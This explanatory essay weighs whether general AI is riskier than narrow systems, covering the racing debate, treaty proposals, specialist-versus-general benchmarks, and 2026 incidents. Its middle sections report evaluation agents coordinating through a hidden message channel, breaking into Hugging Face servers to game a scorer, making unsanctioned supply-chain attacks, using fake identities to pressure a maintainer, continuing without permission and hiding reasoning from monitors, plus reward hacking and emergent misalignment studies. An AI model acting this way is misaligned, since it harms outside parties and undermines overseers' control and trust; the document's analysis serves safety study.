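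In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped together, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its work a "calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

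Yudkowsky accepts that restraint by one developer doesn't protect anyone from the rest. In *AGI Ruin* he asks what an AI system would have to do to prevent every rival from building a dangerous one. His example, which he says he doesn't recommend, is to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. A system able to do that would itself be extremely dangerous. He writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Building AlphaFold, though more useful, wouldn't stop it either.

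However, Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that careful developers should build superintelligence first. He thinks nobody knows how to control it, so it makes no difference who builds it. In his essay, he acknowledges that restraint by the leading developers would only delay it unless progress in chips and software stopped worldwide. He and Nate Soares now argue for a treaty to ban superintelligence. Soares told the podcast host Jon Bateman in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025) that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop it.

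Amodei's bet therefore makes sense only if a careful developer that reached powerful AI first could keep it under control, or use its position to make others more careful. He thinks research on steering models has a good chance of succeeding in time. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the technical problem should regard Anthropic as one more competitor. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei's essay as essentially a commitment to racing.

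The main reply to the argument from rivals is that governments can bind all the rivals by treaty. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that even North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons, has never used them, because it understands that nobody would win. Both arguments assume that leaders would come to believe in the danger. A government that shared Barnett's estimate of the risk might well prefer the economic and military advantages.

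Supporters of a treaty also have precedents. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions the bans on biological and chemical weapons, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which offered civilian nuclear power to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. The speaker warns that a treaty on AI would still be far from routine. Aguirre adds that armies could probably have produced cloned or genetically engineered soldiers by now but have chosen not to.

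Aguirre thinks a ban would be enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in 2022, when he wrote that GPUs are everywhere and that algorithms keep improving. Aguirre concedes part of this, citing a finding that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most advanced AI, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 100 in five years, and inspectors would have to find much smaller computer clusters. Chip controls might therefore work for some years, but not indefinitely.

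Amodei also wants democratic countries to deny authoritarian ones chips and the equipment to make them, which he thinks would slow them by a few years. Democracies could then use some of that time to build powerful AI more carefully, under a common legal framework governing competition among their own companies. So even in his account, rivals' speed depends partly on policy. His argument gives a company much more reason not to stop alone than it gives a government to let all its companies race.

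Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster AI development, moved some way towards restraint after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that he said on a podcast that the industry may have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed a petition for pacing, went further, saying that people must coordinate to slow down to survive. Altman's "may" leaves OpenAI a good deal of freedom, and pacing general AI is very different from giving it up for narrow tools.

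## Does breadth itself produce dangerous behaviour?

Giving up general AI for narrow tools would make people safer only if generality adds to the danger. Broad training might give a model dangerous skills that nobody meant to teach it. A model that knows about many things might also find ways to reach its goal that fall outside its assigned task, where a narrower model would fail. Developers and testers published evidence on both possibilities in 2026, but it is harder to interpret than the headlines suggested.

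### Hacking skill as a by-product

The clearest example of an unplanned skill is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic gave early access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before such a model became widely available.

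The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

This is good evidence that a dangerous skill can come from training aimed at something else, though in this case the two were fairly close. Finding a security flaw is a lot like debugging, so a model that could only write and repair code would probably pick up much of the same ability. The case therefore supports the worry about by-products more than the worry about breadth. It also relies on Anthropic's account of its own training.

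On 7 August, OpenAI reported large advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity with GPT-6 Astra, and said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in the company's own safety framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The rating means that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

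Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on easy, medium and hard challenges, but left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved and solved none in the top category. The Critical rating measures only what Astra can do, not where the skill came from or whether Astra would use it without being asked.

### What happened at Hugging Face

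The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest known case of AI agents going outside their task. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to see the models' full ability.

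METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

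OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, but did not compromise Modal's own platform. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

The agents had little to gain from most of this. Many of the exercises seem to have had no solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on such exercises looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would check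 their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed, but they spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. In both explanations, they wanted a better score. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in.

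Breadth helped them at several points. A system trained only to exploit flaws in programs couldn't have read a research paper and drawn conclusions from it about the grading. It wouldn't have known that Hugging Face might hold relevant data, or been able to divide the work with hundreds of other agents through written messages.

OpenAI, however, attributes the behaviour mostly to other causes: the impossible exercises, the models' persistence over long periods and the influence of messages from other agents. The internal model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. That training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden software library found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. In one of the training runs behind the model, agents probed systems they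 weren't meant to touch more often as training went on.

The test conditions also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. Changing a model's instructions doesn't reduce what it knows, so if the result holds up, a general agent can be fairly safe or quite dangerous without any change in its breadth.

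Both reports warrant caution. METR's researchers had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and caught errors in its work. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of rewarded cheating comes from OpenAI alone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. Such an investigation would be more useful for judging the role of breadth than another description of the attack.

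### Tests with the internet switched on

Later the same month, AISI had its own incident, which is easier to analyse because AISI published the number of runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

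AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment.

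Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. That works out as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

All seven were general-purpose models, so breadth alone doesn't reliably produce this behaviour within a few dozen attempts. The percentages are rough, though, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Some later agents also reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't fully independent.

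AISI gives causes similar to OpenAI's. The agents were persistent, and the exercise was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. But some agents went outside the exercise even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. In a separate account of the tests, OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't specify how agents could use the open internet. AISI isn't yet sure when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

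AISI then ran this kind of test in a simulation and reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it depends on.

OpenAI's own test suggests the opposite. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The company calls Astra its most aligned model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that this announcement left out independent findings in OpenAI's accompanying system card. In the independent tests, Astra created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting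 it.

Both results could be right, because OpenAI designed its test with the Hugging Face incident in mind, and a model may have learned to avoid one kind of trespass without learning to avoid others. A critical review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, doubts that Astra's better behaviour in tests is good news, arguing that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can avoid incriminating itself in its written reasoning. The published results don't settle this, and we can't learn much about breadth from either comparison, since Sol and Astra are both very broad.

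### Narrow systems that cheat

Narrow systems have found unintended ways to score for as long as researchers have trained them with rewards. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

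*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes another program, trained to play the old Atari game Q*bert, which exploited a real software flaw. After finishing the first level, the agent made a seemingly random series of jumps that stopped the game from advancing and earned a huge number of points. It had learned only which moves earned points and had no concept of a software bug.

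Both programs stayed inside their games because they could only press the buttons. Other narrow systems have gone further when their surroundings allowed it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from programs that improve designs by trial and error. One program, meant to repair faulty software, deleted the file that held the correct answers. Another, meant to design a circuit that produced a regular signal, designed a radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers.

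Cheating therefore doesn't require breadth. The ExploitGym agents and the boat program had the same basic fault, which OpenAI calls "reward hacking" in both cases. They differed in how they found their shortcuts and how far those shortcuts reached. The boat program found the lagoon by chance during training and then repeated what had worked. The ExploitGym agents could combine facts about software, websites and research papers to plan something they had probably never tried before.

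Breadth and capability both made that kind of planning possible, but the agents also needed a connection to systems outside the test. In a post on cheating in its cyber evaluations, AISI warns that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or put more effort into hiding it. A very skilled narrow hacking system might do the same.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment come closer to isolating something that only a broad model can do. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice for people who were bored. The original GPT-4o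 never gave misaligned answers to those questions.

A control experiment suggests why. The team trained another copy on the same insecure code, but this time the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That copy didn't become misaligned. The first copy apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people insecure code, and applied it to everything else.

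Later studies found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. It appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, so it doesn't require a highly capable model.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the study closest to the Hugging Face case. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and sabotage. In one test, it tried to undermine code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting,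 it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

A protein model couldn't show this effect. AlphaFold might do worse on other proteins if DeepMind trained it to get one family wrong, but it has no other subjects for the fault to spread to. Urbina's drug-discovery model became dangerous when its objective changed, yet it still only proposed molecules. In a broad model, a mistake in one part of training can affect its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

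Good behaviour can also spread from one subject to another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to realign a misaligned model. Breadth seems to let a model apply what it learned in one subject to others, so the quality of training matters more, but breadth doesn't by itself make behaviour more dangerous.

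Most of these experiments also measured what models said rather than what they did. A chatbot that praises tyranny can upset or mislead people, but it cannot impose it. It is plausible that emergent misalignment contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI has evidence that its internal model had earned rewards for cheating, but nobody has shown that it did. The agents' recorded reasoning was mostly about passing the test and showed little sign of general malice.

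### Which combinations anyone has observed

The agents in the incidents were broad, could act on their own, were good at hacking and could reach outside systems. Because all four traits were present at once, we can't tell from the incidents which one was responsible. The table lists the incidents alongside the other cases.

| System | Broad | Agentic | Skilled at hacking | Route to outside systems | Result |
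|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | No | No | No | No | No comparable behaviour known |
| Boat-racing and Q*bert programs | No | Yes | No | No | Exploited the scoring inside the game |
| GPT-4o after training on insecure code | Yes | No | Limited | No | Harmful answers on unrelated subjects |
| Five other models in AISI's runs | Yes | Yes | Varied | Open internet | No unsanctioned action in 44 runs |
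| GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's runs | Yes | Yes | High | Open internet | Unsanctioned action in 1 of 35 runs |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's runs | Yes | Yes | High | Open internet | Unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs |
| OpenAI's agents in ExploitGym | Yes | Yes | High | Blocked, until agents found a way through | About 700 joined an attack |
| Astra in AISI's simulation | Yes | Yes | Very high | Simulated | Unsanctioned attacks, more often than earlier OpenAI models |
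| Narrow hacking agent | No | Yes | High | Open internet | No known test |

Every system that attacked outsiders was broad, but nobody has tested a narrow system under the same conditions, so these cases don't show that breadth caused the attacks. The comparison in the last row matters most. A narrow hacking agent given an impossible exercise might get stuck and stop, or it might attack whatever else it could reach, since attacking computers would be all it could do.

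Other comparisons are missing too. Testers could give the same impossible tasks to a broad agent with little hacking skill, to see whether it tries to trespass and fails. They could also compare two copies of one model, only one of which was rewarded for cheating during training. OpenAI has come close to a third comparison by keeping the model the same and changing the instructions and surrounding software, which produced the hundredfold drop.

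Some people read the pattern as a trilemma, in which developers can have any two of generality, agency and alignment but never all three. On this view, a Waymo car is agentic and aligned but narrow. Bengio's Scientist AI would be general and aligned but not agentic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were general and agentic but not aligned.

This is a conjecture that nobody has derived from anything firmer, and it fits the evidence only loosely. General agents stayed within their task in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, and Astra did so every time in OpenAI's test. Supporters of the conjecture can reply that these agents would misbehave in some other situation, as Astra did in AISI's simulation, but they could say that however well an agent behaved. The GPT-4o experiments also show that giving up agency isn't enough to secure alignment. It seems reasonable to make the weaker claim that general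 agents are hard to align across all the situations they may meet, because there are so many.

### An experiment that would isolate breadth

To find out what breadth contributes, researchers would have to vary it while holding everything else fixed. They could train two models of the same design, one only on code, network records and security exercises, and the other on those plus a wide range of ordinary text. They would train both until they were equally good at a set of solvable hacking exercises. Both would get the same rewards, the same software for taking actions and the same amount of time.

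Each agent would work in a sealed simulation containing its assigned target and a convincing imitation of the outside world, including a code-sharing site, a company's servers and the scoring system. Half the exercises would have no solution, and the agents wouldn't know which. The researchers would count each model's attempts to act on anything outside its target, successful or not. They would also have to keep the agents from communicating, so that one agent's discovery wasn't counted many times.

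To have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 in AISI's tests (3% and 21%), the researchers would need roughly 50 to 60 independent runs of each model. Detecting a difference of only a few percentage points would take many hundreds.

If the broad model trespassed more, it might have a stronger tendency to leave its task, or it might have more information about where to go. To find out which, the researchers could give both models a map of the simulated outside world, in a form the narrow one could use, and repeat the test. If the gap closed, breadth would be dangerous mainly because of the information it gives a model, and restricting a general agent's access might work nearly as well as building a narrow one. If the gap remained, the case for keeping models narrow would be much stronger.

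The hardest part would be making the two models equally skilled. If the narrow model couldn't match the broad one at hacking, however long it trained, the comparison would fail.

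## Can strong performance be had without breadth?

If narrow systems could match broad ones on each task, people could give up generality and lose little. Otherwise, anyone who insists on narrow systems will have to accept weaker performance.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) see possible safety benefits in narrow systems. But they note that the best models at mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, and that most models for a single field are fine-tuned general models. Developers may build general models only because one model can serve many uses. The researchers test whether strong performance in a single field sometimes requires breadth.

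### A skill that builds on simpler skills

The main experiment uses an artificial task in which one skill combines several others. A neural network receives a row of 68 bits, each 0 or 1. The first four bits are switches, and each switch stands for its own group of four bits among the remaining 64. The input doesn't show which bits belong to which group. When one switch is on, the network must output whether its group contains an odd or even number of 1s. When all four are on, the network must do the same for the 16 bits in all four groups combined.

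The 16-bit question is very hard to learn directly. Changing any one of the 16 bits flips the answer, so a network that has found 15 of them still does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that can already tell whether each four-bit group has an odd or even number of ones only has to combine those four answers. For example, if the groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, two of them are odd, so the total is even.

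Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the 16-bit question alone and 40 on an equal mix of that question and the four small ones. None of the first 40 learned to answer the 16-bit question within two billion examples. In the mixed group, 27 learned it, usually within 200 million examples, though only a fifth of those examples posed it. Networks with two hidden layers of neurons learned it faster and more reliably than networks with one (27 of 40 compared with 19). This fits the explanation that an early layer solves the small groups and a later one combines the results.

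The paper calls this task "fairly contrived" and doesn't claim that real skills depend on each other so strongly. The easy questions were also exact parts of the hard one, so the result supports training on a skill's prerequisites, which might be much less than everything on the internet. Learning calculus, for example, requires algebra but not cooking. For most valuable skills, though, nobody has a list of the prerequisites, and training on everything is one way to make sure they're included.

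### Cutting a skill out of a network

Even if broad training is necessary, a developer could train a broad model and then remove the skills it doesn't need. This is harder when skills share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate hard tasks, then tried to keep one skill and remove the other by pruning, which means removing the neurons that contribute least to the wanted skill. After a little retraining on the wanted task, the networks could often still do part of the unwanted one. The two skills shared neurons, to a degree that varied from one network to the next.

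The team then trained the network further before pruning it, on the wanted skill only, and penalised it for every neuron it used. Training minimised this quantity:

error on the wanted skill + λ × Σ √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

The sum runs over the neurons, the w's are the strengths of one neuron's connections, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a neuron does little for the wanted skill, its connections add more to the penalty than they take off the error, so training shrinks them all towards zero together. After training with this penalty, the team could prune more heavily and could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

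They also compared pruning with distillation, which trains a small model to copy a large one. In a test on handwritten digits, the narrow task was to recognise even digits with 97% accuracy. Distillation and training from scratch couldn't reliably produce a network that did this with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. Pruning could, starting from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons each.

The most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, and the narrow task of predicting Python code. The team removed up to 80% of the neurons in one part of the model and recovered the lost performance with further training on Python. For a given final model size, this took much less data than distilling a new model or training one from scratch. The comparison leaves out the data Meta had already used to train Llama, so it shows that making a narrow model takes little additional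 data for somebody who already has a broad one. Removing neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, which suggests that the model has no distinct set of "Python neurons".

Michaud and colleagues end with two possibilities. A general model may be a large collection of separate skills, in which case a developer should be able to extract a strong specialist from it. Its ability may instead come from one unified method of thinking, in which case a specialist that drops most of that method may always be weaker. Their experiments don't show which is true, so the next best evidence comes from contests between specialists and general models.

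### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), from OpenAI, compares three of its models. The first, o1, was a general model trained to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, was a copy of o1 trained further on programming problems and named after the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students. Engineers also designed a procedure that had o1-ioi write 10,000 solutions to each part of a problem, then grouped programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 solutions. The third, o3, was a later general model that used no such procedure.

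| Model | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | Points at IOI 2024 (up to 50 submissions per problem) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not entered |
| o1-ioi | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The specialist reached that level only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 solutions per problem. For o3, OpenAI sampled about 1,000 solutions per problem and simply submitted the 50 that used the most computing. During training, o3 had also developed a way to check its work. It often wrote a slow but obviously correct program and compared that program's answers with those of its faster solution.

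o1-ioi began as a general model and o3 had more training, so comparing them is not a clean test of specialisation, though people often cite the result as a defeat for specialists. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi is fairer, and the specialised o1-ioi won by more than 500 rating points. Specialising helped a great deal, and a better general model then helped more. The engineers' approach to search also remained useful after o1-ioi. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs to get gold-level results at IOI 2025 from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download.

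In an older example from finance, Bloomberg built BloombergGPT in 2023, a language model with 50 billion parameters and training text that was about half financial. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, did better on several public tests of financial language. GPT-4 was probably much larger, so this comparison again mixes the effects of breadth and scale.

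### Mathematics

In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof trained on 80 million problems, then trained again for each hard problem using only variants of that problem. Together, the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result. They needed two to three days, and experts first had to translate the problems into formal language.

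A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, scored 35 points, enough for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the 4.5 hours that students get. An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI got the same score, though former medallists, rather than the IMO, graded its proofs.

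Google had given its Gemini model extra training on theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions and some tips on IMO problems, so this result doesn't clearly favor breadth. When *MathArena* (2025) tested models on the same competition, they scored below 40%. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a specialist system that did equally well that year, producing formally checked solutions to five of the six problems. However, people translated the problem statements for it, and its model had over 200 billion parameters, so it was narrow but not small. According to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), about half of the AI systems with claimed gold-medal results in 2025 used formal methods.

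By 2026 the contest had become so easy for the leading systems that it could no longer separate them. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, both earned perfect scores from the official graders. An investor announced full marks for four more models, but according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents based on Claude did the grading.

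Harder tests of proof-writing still show an advantage for specialised models. On the advanced part of one leaderboard, Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, DeepSeek's mathematical model scored 61.9 in March 2026, while GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 35.7 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 30. On a related leaderboard from April, Wizwand's *Proof writing on IMO-ProofBench*, QED-Nano, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 56.9, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 58.7. QED-Nano reached that score with software that uses extra computation on each problem, and scored 40 without it. These results are some of the best evidence that small specialised models can keep up with general ones, at least on problems of a known kind.

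Research is less predictable, and most of its recent headlines have come from general models. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, says that systems like AlphaProof search a narrow space that people fix in advance, and a program checks each attempt. In May 2026, by contrast, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, using a construction from algebraic number theory. Nine mathematicians checked the argument. A system built only for plane geometry would not have had that construction. But this breadth is all within mathematics, so the result doesn't show that a mathematical model needs to know about medicine or law.

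Other claims deserve more caution. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days it withdrew three and revised fourteen, according to Liu.

Liu also describes a middle case, in which researchers add specialised software to a general model. GPT-6 Astra, guided by experts, failed to find a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry called the Hartshorne conjecture. Pharos, a system that organises many copies of the same model like a research group, found one in 20 hours. Liu helped to build Pharos, so this isn't an independent test. If the finding holds up, it shows, as o1-ioi did, that specialising can add a lot to a general model, though it doesn't make the underlying model any narrower.

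### Protein structure

Specialized models have kept their lead longest in AlphaFold's field. AlphaFold 3 extended the earlier system to predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of DeepMind, announced a successor called IsoDDE. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*, the company says IsoDDE doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on proteins and drug-like molecules that differ a lot from its training examples. Outsiders can't easily check this because Isomorphic hasn't released the model. In May, Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, an open structure predictor built alongside a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences.

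The strongest challenge from a general model is in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. OpenAI reports that its latest models matched or beat specialised ones on most of its computer-based protein tasks, using only reasoning and ordinary code. Researchers could tell a model in words where a new protein should attach and how many coils it should have, whereas a specialised model often needs new software or more training to accept a new kind of instruction. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to five targets.

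But OpenAI, reporting its own results, also says the general model was still clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory tests, so those tests don't show what the general model could do alone.

Independent evidence is more limited. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) tested three leading models on 12 proteins and found that they could infer features of a protein's structure from its sequence well above chance. No model worked out the function of more than half of the proteins, and the study did not compare the models with AlphaFold. None of this evidence shows a general model rivalling AlphaFold 3 at predicting whole structures, let alone IsoDDE.

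Developers can avoid choosing between general and specialised systems by letting a general model use a specialised one. Anthropic's Claude Science, launched in June 2026, is a workspace that gives the company's existing models access to research tools and more than 60 scientific databases, according to Exame's *Corrida entre DeepMind, Anthropic e Meta vai além dos chatbots* (2026). *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) joins the two more closely. Its general language model, also called Calpha, can answer in words or pass its internal representation of a protein to SimpleFold, a specialised structure predictor. So far the model handles only single protein chains. It also lost some generality, as its score on a sample of general-knowledge questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3% after training on proteins.

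DeepMind has moved towards general models. It broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026 and assigned several of its scientists to projects built on Gemini, according to KultureGeek's *Google DeepMind démantèle l’équipe AlphaFold pour accélérer sur Gemini*. Others went to Isomorphic, and John Jumper left for Anthropic. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, says AlphaFold had largely accomplished the task it was built for, which is a simpler explanation than DeepMind considering specialised models outdated. A specialised model can remain the best tool for its job even when its developers want to work on something else.

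### Anthropic's disputed enzyme discovery

Biologists also have questions that no structure predictor could answer. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched a huge database over 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, so the company thinks the system might be useful for editing genes.

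Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings but had shared important parts with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raises the possibility that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

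The dispute is about where the idea came from, which affects how much we can learn about breadth from this case. If Anthropic is right, a general model recognised something worth investigating without a definition of "interesting", which a specialist model would have needed. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the model may have been recalling a person's judgement. Either way, the find is preliminary. Earlier research had already identified the enzyme itself, nobody has shown what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed. It is weak evidence that general agents make discoveries, and somewhat better evidence that they can carry out a large, loosely specified search that might take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

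### Which tasks favour a specialist

Protein folding has a clear score, plenty of data and little need for outside context, which are conditions where one might expect a specialist to do best. But a clear score also helps general models, because their developers can train on the same problems and use the same automatic checkers. General models caught up quickly in contest programming and formal mathematics, which also have clear scores.

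The more important difference seems to be how much a model can learn about the task from ordinary text. Programs and proofs are written down, often with explanations, so a model trained on a lot of text already has much of what it needs to produce them. The position of each atom in a protein depends on physics and evolution, and text about proteins is only of limited help in predicting it. If this is right, specialized models should stay competitive longest on data that people don't usually put into words, such as molecular structures, weather measurements and sensor readings.

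| Task | Clear score | How much ordinary text helps | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
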